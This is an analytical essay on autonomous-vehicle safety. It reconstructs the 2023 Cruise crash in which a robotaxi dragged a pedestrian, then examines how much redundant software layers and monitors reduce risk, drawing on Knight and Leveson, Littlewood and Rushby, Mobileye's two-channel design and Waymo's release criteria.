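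The second error was in the map. The car was already in the outermost lane, where this maneuver was supposed to end. But the map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop and kept the car moving to find one.

Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Based on its description, correcting either error would probably have kept the car stopped. Even with both errors, the car would not have dragged the woman if its software had waited for remote advice before moving. Koopman notes that the car requested remote help but started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

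### What ended the dragging

The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of the left side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Koopman infers that the software's training data lacked images of legs sticking out from under a car.

A fault-monitoring layer cut the dragging short. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which set off the traction control at 3.8 seconds. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from that of the other wheels, and at 5.8 seconds the accumulated difference put the car into a degraded state. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car took another three seconds to come to rest, which fits the gradual stop in Cruise's published scheme.

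The monitor therefore limited the harm without identifying its cause. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars could keep driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while searching for a place to pull over. This car stopped after 20 feet partly by luck, since the monitor could respond only because the pedestrian's body had interfered with a wheel.

Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. They had no time to prevent this second movement. One later described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman found no sign that the staff called the emergency services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Rescuers later used the remote link to ask staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

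Duplicate computers, brakes and power supplies had no part to play, since nothing had broken.

### Recall 23E-086 and the end of Cruise

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Quinn Emanuel reports that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving with the same collision logic for another three weeks.

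California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging before that day's briefings. The firm believed that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video but never pointed out the dragging, and that connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. It concluded that the evidence it had reviewed so far did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but it had not interviewed any regulators.

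Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023; NHTSA recall 23E-086), submitted on 2 November, covers the collision detection software in 950 vehicles. The defect could make a car pull over when it should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise stated that with the updated software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October. Cruise did not explain in the filing how the new logic distinguishes cases where the car should pull over from those where it should stay put.

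Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, there was at most about a one in ten chance that one would occur in the million driverless miles Cruise had celebrated in February. Those miles were therefore very weak evidence that pulling over after a collision was safe.

The remedy changed what the car did after hitting someone, but the filing lists no change to how the car predicted collisions between other road users or how fast it drove past a pedestrian stranded in the next lane. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts and five collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had taken avoiding action. The agency closed the case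 in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's business operations. It made no finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough.

Vogt had resigned by then. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise had also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. Cruise's pause lasted until 13 May 2024, according to a later recall filing about other software (Cruise, 2024).

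### Whether the car could have avoided her

In a blog post accompanying the two investigations, Cruise wrote that a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". The police also found the Nissan's driver most at fault, and cited the woman for crossing against the signal. Koopman accepts that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan, but he argues that robotaxis have to respond reasonably to other people's mistakes, and that this one had several chances to avoid hitting the woman.

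Exponent's figures support him more than its conclusions do. It calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her, which was when she landed in its lane. That left no time to detect and confirm the hazard, so missing this deadline is understandable. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, in view of the car's cameras. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with the deadline it calculated.

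The comparison with a human driver is more favourable to Cruise. Exponent allows a person 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and just over a second more to stop. Even a driver who started reacting when the Nissan hit the pedestrian would probably not have stopped in time. Human performance is a reasonable standard for assigning blame, but a low one for a company that argues for automation partly because it reacts faster.

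Koopman also objects to the car's speed, which more than doubled while the woman was crossing its lane. He thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers to take care and either slow down or take "any other action" necessary to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk. That wording leaves room for dispute, but it is clearer that the higher speed increased the car's stopping distance.

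If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been about 13 metres from her when she landed back there, twice the actual distance. Even with 0.8 seconds between her fall and full braking, it would have needed only about 7 metres to stop at 8 metres per second squared. To be cautious around someone stranded between lanes of traffic, the car would only have had to hold that speed for a few seconds.

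The dragging is much less disputed. Exponent itself concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move.

A car that waits before pulling over blocks a lane. In the invented city-street figures used earlier to compare stopping places, each minute in the lane added two expected serious injuries per million stops. By those figures, waiting one minute is safer than moving at once if moving has more than a two-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring someone trapped under the car. That chance is surely far higher after a collision with a presumed pedestrian whom the software can no longer locate. Koopman's case for waiting is therefore strong, even allowing for San Francisco's complaints about blocked streets.

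Most of this evidence comes from Cruise's side. Exponent relied on data Cruise supplied and did not review the company's wider safety systems. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that Quinn Emanuel represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Koopman worked from the same redacted documents, so he could not check the hidden parts of the design either.

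### Moving without a correct picture of the scene

Pulling over is safe only if the ADS correctly locates the people around and under the car. Its estimates of their positions are least reliable after a collision. People may be too close for the sensors to detect, or in postures that are rare in the training data, so the system can fail to track a pedestrian who is still there. Cruise's software had just braked for something it treated as a possible person, yet with no pedestrian tracked, it let the car move without establishing where that person was.

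Several of the layers also depended on the same faulty tracking data. Poor tracking delayed recognition of the hazard, then caused the system that located the impact to misplace it and select the wrong maneuver. Because this was a common-cause failure, another check that used the same data would probably not have helped. The wheel monitor worked because it measured physical resistance to the car's motion instead of relying on tracking.

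Koopman recommends that a car not move after a crash until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car. Staying still requires no new path and no correct map, so it is the better default when the software may be wrong about the scene. There are exceptions, such as a car stopped on a railway crossing, and a person looking through the cameras could often identify them. But that person has to respond quickly, and the San Francisco power cut showed that a company cannot always count on a quick response.

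## How much protection a second layer adds

A second layer adds the most protection when it works in situations where the first fails, and much less when the two tend to fail together. Cruise's car had several layers, but poor tracking data weakened more than one of them at once.

### The joint-failure formula

Call a situation a demand if the car will crash unless at least one layer responds correctly. The probability that both layers fail on a demand is:

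P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

- P(A) is the probability that the main planner fails.
- P(B | A) is the probability that the checker fails, given that the planner has failed.

Suppose the planner and the checker each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, the chance that the checker fails when the planner does, P(B | A), is also one in 10,000, and both fail together once in 100 million demands. If instead 1 percent of the planner's failures have a cause that also makes the checker fail, such as spray on a shared lens, both fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often. Improving the checker's software would then barely reduce joint failures, because the shared cause accounts for 99 percent of them.

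Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some situations are hard for both. Suppose 1 percent of demands are hard, such as a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, and each layer fails on one in 100 of these and never on the rest. Each layer then fails once in 10,000 demands overall. Even if the layers fail independently of each other on the hard demands, both fail together once in a million demands, compared with once in 100 million if their failures were independent across all demands.

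*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the probability that both layers fail as the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance term. This term is positive when the layers tend to fail on the same demands and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. With a negative term, two layers can in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent. This is the best argument for pairing a camera with radar, which doesn't need light.

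### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separate people write versions of the same program, several versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. Engineers once hoped the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

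Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two tests eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were far worse than this average. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of the same tests. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Many other pairs never failed together.

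The programmers made similar mistakes. Four compared angles by comparing their cosines, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds numbers. At least two forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults affected two or more programs.

In the Knight and Leveson experiment, students wrote programs of about 1,000 lines at most, all for the same problem. Some proponents of multiversion programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded that multiplying failure rates overstates the benefit of extra versions, not that extra versions are useless. Littlewood and Rushby add that the benefit can still be considerable on average, and that Airbus's diverse flight controls have a very good record.

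For a robotaxi, the result means that having a separate team write the checker is not enough to justify multiplying the two layers' failure probabilities. Learned software may have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) presents evidence that simple neural networks using data from the same sensor make correlated errors. That evidence doesn't directly cover a camera paired with lidar or radar.

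According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the question has returned because AI has made programs easy to write, and people are experimenting with many versions of a program written from one specification. If one language model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### A checker simple enough to be perfect

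Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply probabilities for two layers without assuming that the layers fail independently. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and simple enough that it might have none.

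For the simple channel, they replace the probability that it fails on a given demand with the probability that it has any flaw at all. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails, because it catches everything the complex channel misses.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails every time the complex channel does.
3. The pair then fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel has a flaw is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

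The result is an upper bound:

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

- p_A is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand.
- p_B is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

Nobody knows either value exactly, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could make both estimates too low. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for causes that defeat both channels. With p_A at one in 1,000, p_B at one in 100 and C at one in 100,000, the bound is about two in 100,000, half of it from C. They doubt that assessors could justify a much smaller C, so better channels would not reduce the total by much.

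The bound requires a simple channel that engineers can analyse exhaustively, ideally with machine-checked proofs. The channel must pass every test, because a single failure proves it is imperfect. The channels must also share almost nothing, or C grows. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

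A road checker's code could plausibly meet these conditions, since the RSS formula for following distance is short and its proof is clear. But even perfect code is useful only if the property it checks corresponds to the actual danger.

Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A300 that stalled in 1997. One of its monitors treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instruments during the recovery. How well the property a monitor checks matches the event it is meant to detect varies, so Littlewood and Rushby assess the match in terms of reliability rather than perfection.

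A road checker has the same weakness, because it may measure no object within the stopping distance even when someone is in the way. Zoox's geometric corridor check comes closest to the ideal, but it can miss a low or distant person, and a single such miss is enough to make it imperfect. No road checker described so far meets the conditions for the most important event, hitting someone. A checker could meet them for narrower properties, such as whether a path is recent and within the limits of the steering.

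Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from mechanisms that a monitor shares with the system it watches, such as sensors, separately. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the monitor's code has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and 5 percent of the planner's errors come from sensor data that the monitor also uses. Flaws in the monitor's code then cause at most one undetected error in 10 million hours. The shared data cause one in 200,000 hours, at least 50 times as many.

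The figure for the code also differs from an ordinary failure rate because every car in a fleet runs the same checker. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, that is the chance that all the cars have it.

### Mobileye's two channels

Most developers combine camera, radar and lidar data into one model of the surroundings. To avoid relying on shared sensors, Mobileye builds one model from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar, and applies RSS to each, according to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). It ran two fleets of development cars, one for each set of sensors, to show that either set could drive a car by itself. Amnon Shashua, the chief executive, compared the pair to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same time.

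Mobileye's *True Redundancy* claims that using two separate channels reduces the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. The arithmetic works if the channels fail independently. To show with 95 percent confidence that one channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without a failure. Showing directly that the whole system fails less than once in 100 million hours would take about 300 million hours without a failure.

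*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) multiplies the failure rates of two channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours to get a system that fails once in 100 million hours. This counts any two failures in the same hour as a joint failure. If each failure lasted only a second, independent channels would fail at the same time about once in 180 billion hours. Practically every real joint failure would then have a shared cause, and the multiplication leaves those failures out. If 1 percent of one channel's failures also affected the other, both would fail together about once in a million hours.

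Testing can't easily rule that out. To show that fewer than 1 percent of the camera channel's failures also affect the other channel, a company would need about 300 camera failures with none shared. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 3 million hours. Showing that the shared fraction is as low as one in 10,000, as independence implies here, takes 300 million hours, and the method was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

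Some failures are likely to affect both layers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two reasons: the layers may rely on the same outside system, such as GPS, and their sensors may perform poorly in similar situations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software delays, which can corrupt data before fusion, and calibration errors, which can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy. It classifies these faults but does not measure how often they defeat several sensors together.

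Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Navigant Research, argued in an article carried by MacSurfer that combining systems multiplies the possible failure modes, because the code that merges their results can also have bugs. Mobileye keeps its channels separate for longer than most developers, which leaves less to merge, but the car still needs a way to decide what to do when the channels disagree.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

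Three systems can vote on a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake. Braking whenever any one of three sensors signals a need to would triple the rate of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025). A majority vote avoids most of that unnecessary braking. But there may be no majority on a lane's position, because each system can give a different one.

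In their 2024 presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz assign three roles. The primary system proposes an answer, such as where the lane runs. The guardian judges whether that answer is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses the fallback system's answer. For a yes-or-no choice, this scheme gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye explains this using a camera as the primary system, radar as the guardian and lidar as the fallback.

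The presentation states a theorem: if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system's error is of the order of ε². There are three ways for the combination to fail:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian correctly rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong.

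Each needs two failures, so its probability is about ε², and the total is about 3ε². If ε is one in 1,000, the combination fails about three times in a million. If the guardian shares 1 percent of the primary's errors, the total rises to about 13 in a million, still far below the 1,000 in a million for the primary alone.

Mobileye also argues for training the systems separately. In a simplified mathematical model, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz found that one network trained on all the sensors can learn to rely on those that are easiest to interpret and gain little from the camera for a long time, which keeps its error near ε. The model assumes that sensor errors are independent, so it supports separate training but doesn't show that real sensors fail independently.

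Other developers have reached similar designs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a system that switches to a safe fallback path when at least two of its sensor channels detect a violated safety limit. The paper notes that this system strongly resembles Mobileye's scheme and that BMW's Level 3 system uses a slightly more complicated architecture. It also concludes that each channel must keep its original integrity level, even though there are several.

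Mobileye has since put less weight on failure rates alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) write that a long time between failures is critical but not sufficient. They also require the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

### Retraining the driver changes what the monitor is worth

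A measured value of P(B | A) applies only to the version of the driving software that was tested. Developers retrain that software often, and each new version makes different mistakes.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested the effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate, hand-written monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They replayed every crash, letting the monitor brake during the last two seconds. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented, or 1 − P(B | A).

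The table compares the second version of the driver with the fifth.

| Traffic | Driver | Crashes per km, driver alone | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Second version | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | Fifth version | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second version | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth version | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

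In the heavier vehicle traffic, the fifth version alone crashed 26 percent less often than the second. With the monitor added to both, the fifth crashed 18 percent more often than the second. The monitor hadn't changed, but the network had learned to avoid many of the crashes the monitor could prevent, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. Applying the second version's coverage figures to the fifth would have underestimated its average crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent.

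The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any robotaxi, and the team trained only one series of networks. They present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their method also ignored crashes caused by false alarms, so the monitor could not increase the measured crash rate.

A milder version seems likely in practice. Suppose a driver makes 100 dangerous errors in a given distance. Ninety are of a kind that the monitor catches 99 percent of the time, and 10 are of a kind that it catches only 20 percent of the time, so about nine get through. If retraining removes 80 of the first kind, the driver makes a fifth as many errors, but about eight still get through, a reduction of only about a tenth.

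By contrast, *SafetyNet* (2021) reports that a rule-based fallback layer cut a learned planner's simulated collisions by 95 percent and kept them close to zero however mature the planner was. The most common triggers were paths that left the drivable surface or met the predicted position of another road user. A geometric check can catch such errors from any version of the planner, provided the map and predictions are right. The layer also increased overly passive driving by 29.5 percent.

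Newer measurements are scarce. The 2026 *Mosaic* tests used the same two planners throughout, so they don't show how much the checker would help with a retrained planner.

### What a claim of independence would need

To justify multiplying its layers' failure rates, a company would have to publish how often the layers fail together. Joint failures are hard to count, mainly because they may go unrecorded. If both systems miss a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, neither records a disagreement.

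The company therefore needs a third way to establish what was actually there, such as having people review a random sample of drives. Mobileye labels some recordings automatically, using later frames and a powerful lidar to identify what was present. This checks a camera well but a radar-lidar channel less well, because both the labeling system and the channel could miss an object that reflects laser light poorly.

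The useful data would include:

- how many dangerous errors the main system made, and how many of them the second system caught in time to prevent a crash
- the definition of an error, and whether it covers misses that ended harmlessly
- the same counts for night, rain, high speed and each type of road user, since an average can hide the conditions in which both fail
- the software versions tested, with new counts after each retraining
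- how often the second system intervened needlessly
- everything the two systems share, including sensors, maps, calibration, clocks and training data

Mobileye counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash. That definition suits an estimate of crash rates, but it excludes most of the evidence about whether two channels miss the same people. Harmless misses are far more common, so they could reveal a strong correlation between the channels' errors early, although they might not follow the same pattern as the misses that cause crashes.

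A company could also make a smaller claim. If the second system catches all of 30 representative dangerous errors, that supports a tenfold reduction in risk with about 95 percent confidence. If one such error occurs every 10,000 hours, a fleet of 4,000 cars driving 15 hours a day would produce 30 in five days. Supporting a hundredfold reduction would require catching all of 300 errors, which the fleet would take 50 days to produce. Supporting a ten-thousandfold reduction would require catching all of 30,000, which would take nearly 14 years without a change to the software.

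## What the Waymo and Zoox safety cases rest on

Waymo and Zoox explain how they decide that a car is safe enough to carry the public, but they don't publish how often their layers fail together. Readers can infer from these explanations which claims depend on the fallback layers and which depend on testing the learned driver.

### Waymo's three layers

In 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* divided the company's safety work into layers for hardware, driving behaviour and operations. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues turned these layers into three classes of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot left by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, such as an intruder getting into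 a car. The classes overlap, since an electronic fault can lead to dangerous driving, but they help Waymo divide the work among its teams.

Waymo sorts its evidence about driving behaviour along five dimensions. One separates driving with everything working from driving in a degraded state. Fallback belongs under the degraded state and has no layer of its own in this scheme. The other dimensions are the severity of the possible harm, whether the car started a conflict or responded to one, the type of skill involved, and whether the evidence concerns single events or overall rates.

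Degraded driving is hard to compare with human driving. Favarò and colleagues point out that a robotaxi with a blown tyre could reasonably be compared with a human driver in the same situation, but data on such events are scarce. A failed driving computer may have no human equivalent. Waymo can therefore compare a car without faults with human drivers, but it has to judge much of its fallback against requirements that its own engineers wrote.

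### The twelve approval criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new release. The table sorts them by layer.

| Layer | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| All three | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and verified the remedies |
| All three | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
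| All three | Risk management | Whether teams are resolving known risks on time |
| All three | Field safety | How staff find and act on new risks in service |
| Architectural | Cybersecurity | How likely and how harmful attacks could be |
| Architectural and behavioural | Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm each bug could plausibly cause |
| Behavioural | Collision avoidance testing | How the car handles conflicts that others start, compared with a model driver |
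| Behavioural | Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates, compared with those of human drivers |
| Behavioural | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and strandings |
| Behavioural | Rules of the road | How well the car obeys traffic rules |
| Behavioural | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Behavioural | High-severity assessment | How the car handles situations that could cause grave injuries |

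Six of the twelve concern behaviour alone. They measure how the assembled system drives, so if a backup layer prevents a crash, the result counts towards the whole car's performance and doesn't show which layer prevented it.

System safety covers fallback more directly. Engineers list the possible causes of each hazard, including malfunctions, weaknesses in a working system and foreseeable misuse. They estimate how likely each cause is and the worst harm it could plausibly do if left unaddressed. If the risk exceeds a set target, the cause needs a remedy, such as a second brake system. Waymo considers the work complete when engineers have finished the analyses and verified the resulting safety requirements. Under verification and validation, each requirement has a measurable test, and Waymo tracks any failed or missing test that leaves more than a "very low" risk.

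These two criteria mostly cover whether engineers did the work and whether the parts passed their tests. They show that Waymo tests its backup computer, but not how many injuries the backup prevents.

Impeded progress is the criterion most likely to reveal the drawbacks of fallback. Waymo calls an event a stop if the car can recover and a stranding if someone has to retrieve it. It compares the predicted rates with targets for stops near fast roads, delays to other vehicles, and trips that end with a retrieval. It also estimates how much these events add to the collision rate. By these definitions, most stoppages during the San Francisco power cut were stops, and only those that ended in a manual retrieval were strandings.

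This criterion also prevents a car from passing by stopping whenever it is uncertain. Such a car might have a low collision rate, but it would repeatedly block traffic. An average rate can still hide clustering, because a fleet could meet its yearly target even if most of its stops happened on one afternoon in one city.

### Predicting crashes that test drivers prevented

To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes with simulated ones. Some of the simulations replay old recordings with new software. Others start from moments when a test driver took control, and estimate what would have happened otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes part of this second method, which works as follows:

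1. Engineers simulate the path the car would have taken if the test driver had not intervened.
2. If that path overlaps the recorded path of another road user, a model of human collision avoidance replaces the recording. For example, if the robotaxi would have slowed for a pedestrian, the model estimates when the driver behind would have braked or swerved.
3. If a collision still occurs in the simulation, engineers estimate its severity.
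4. They add these collisions to the observed ones and compare the rates with human crash rates, adjusted for similar roads and conditions.

The result is sensitive to the model of the other driver. In the earlier example, a driver following one second behind a robotaxi took 1.5 seconds to react and hit it. With a reaction time of 0.9 seconds and equally hard braking, there would have been no collision. Waymo calibrates its models on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

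The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives decides, without a formula for combining the twelve results. One failing indicator seldom blocks a deployment, although single events have done so before. The board can approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, starting with part of the fleet or capping the total mileage. A mileage cap reduces the number of crashes expected before Waymo learns more, but it doesn't lower the risk per mile.

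Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks and first need to settle which metrics to use. That explains why there is no industry standard, but Waymo could still disclose the targets it uses now.

### Collision avoidance testing

Waymo has published the most about its collision avoidance tests. In December 2022, Kusano and colleagues described the tests Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, on roads with speed limits of up to 30 mph. Every scenario began with another road user doing something unexpected, such as running a red light or stepping out from behind a truck.

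Waymo compared its software with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone. Waymo notes that no such person exists, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. Engineers fitted the model's response time to recordings of real drivers who were watching the road. The model reacts sooner when a surprise develops faster. It also responds more quickly to conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than to those with vehicles, which makes the comparison harder for Waymo's software.

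Once the model reacts, Waymo simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to pick one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond, so it is a demanding standard for emergency reactions.

The study ran more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 percent of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. Staff staged most of the scenarios on a test track and recorded the sensor data. Engineers could then change the speeds or positions of the other road users in simulation to make a crash more likely. They created fully synthetic versions of scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage.

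Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and into two broad groups for vehicles and vulnerable road users. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model in every group, on the number of collisions and the number likely to cause serious injury. A collision counted as likely to cause serious injury if the chance was at least 5 percent for a crash between vehicles, 1.5 percent for a child on foot, or 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The software passed, though Kusano and colleagues don't give its scores.

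Staff checked the simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track, with a real car and soft mannequins, to confirm that it predicted at least as many collisions as occurred there. Across about ten runs of the whole evaluation with the same software, the collision score for a group of scenarios rarely changed by more than 1.5 percent of the scenarios in that group.

Waymo checked its scenario library against 419 simulated collisions from road tests in which the other party had started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them (25 percent), and nearly half of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing situations and expects the library to become representative over time. A falling share of uncovered events in later batches would support that expectation, but the study reports only one batch.

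The study also leaves out two things that matter for fallback. It doesn't test sensor failures or other faults, which Waymo covers with hazard analysis, component tests and other simulations. A pass is therefore evidence of how well a car without faults reacts, but not that it can stop safely after a fault. The study also doesn't estimate the risk that an evasive maneuver causes a second crash with someone outside the original conflict, such as a driver coming up behind.

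### The road record since then

Road results now provide stronger evidence than the 2022 simulations. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. The comparison covers more than 220 million miles through March 2026. Waymo's cars also had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 percent fewer airbag deployments. Analysts quoted by Quartz caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had 64 percent fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles and 90 percent fewer in San Francisco.

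These figures include real faults, stops and mistakes by remote staff, none of which the collision avoidance tests cover. They are good evidence that the whole service has been safer than human driving on those roads. But they measure the fallback layers and the learned driver together, and they describe software that Waymo has since replaced or will replace, so the safety of each new release still has to be predicted.

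### Caution before the emergency

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo stressed that the child appeared suddenly and claimed that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed.

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this kind of comparison starts too late, because NIEON measures how a car reacts once a conflict is visible, but a careful driver near a school slows down before any child appears. He makes the same objection to Zoox, which called it "unavoidable" when its robotaxi hit an opening car door six days earlier.

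In an example with invented numbers, a child steps out 10 metres ahead and every driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Approach speed | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 40 km/h | 0.3 seconds | Hits the child at 15 km/h |
| Attentive human | 40 km/h | 0.8 seconds | Hits the child at 37 km/h |
| Attentive human who slowed down early | 24 km/h | 0.8 seconds | Stops 1.9 metres short |

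The robotaxi easily outperforms an attentive human who approaches at the same speed, but does worse than a slower-reacting human who had slowed down near the school. Waymo's test seems vulnerable to this problem. Kusano and colleagues note that a release that braked earlier and harder for pedestrians also changed when the model driver began to react. The model's behaviour therefore depends at least partly on how the robotaxi approaches.

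Waymo's wider framework allows for early caution. Favarò and colleagues treat staying out of conflicts as a separate skill from avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun, and their examples of safety measures include limiting speed where the view is blocked. The high-severity assessment also covers conflicts that the robotaxi starts. Koopman's criticism therefore applies directly to the collision avoidance tests but less to the safety case as a whole. However, Waymo has published no comparable pass-or-fail result for early caution, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car in Santa Monica had been cautious enough.

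Koopman also argues that the public will judge robotaxis by individual crashes, whatever the averages show. Waymo accepts much of this argument, at least in writing. Its 2025 criteria combine overall rates with reviews of single events, and Favarò and colleagues reject the idea that one must choose between the two.

### Zoox's single estimate

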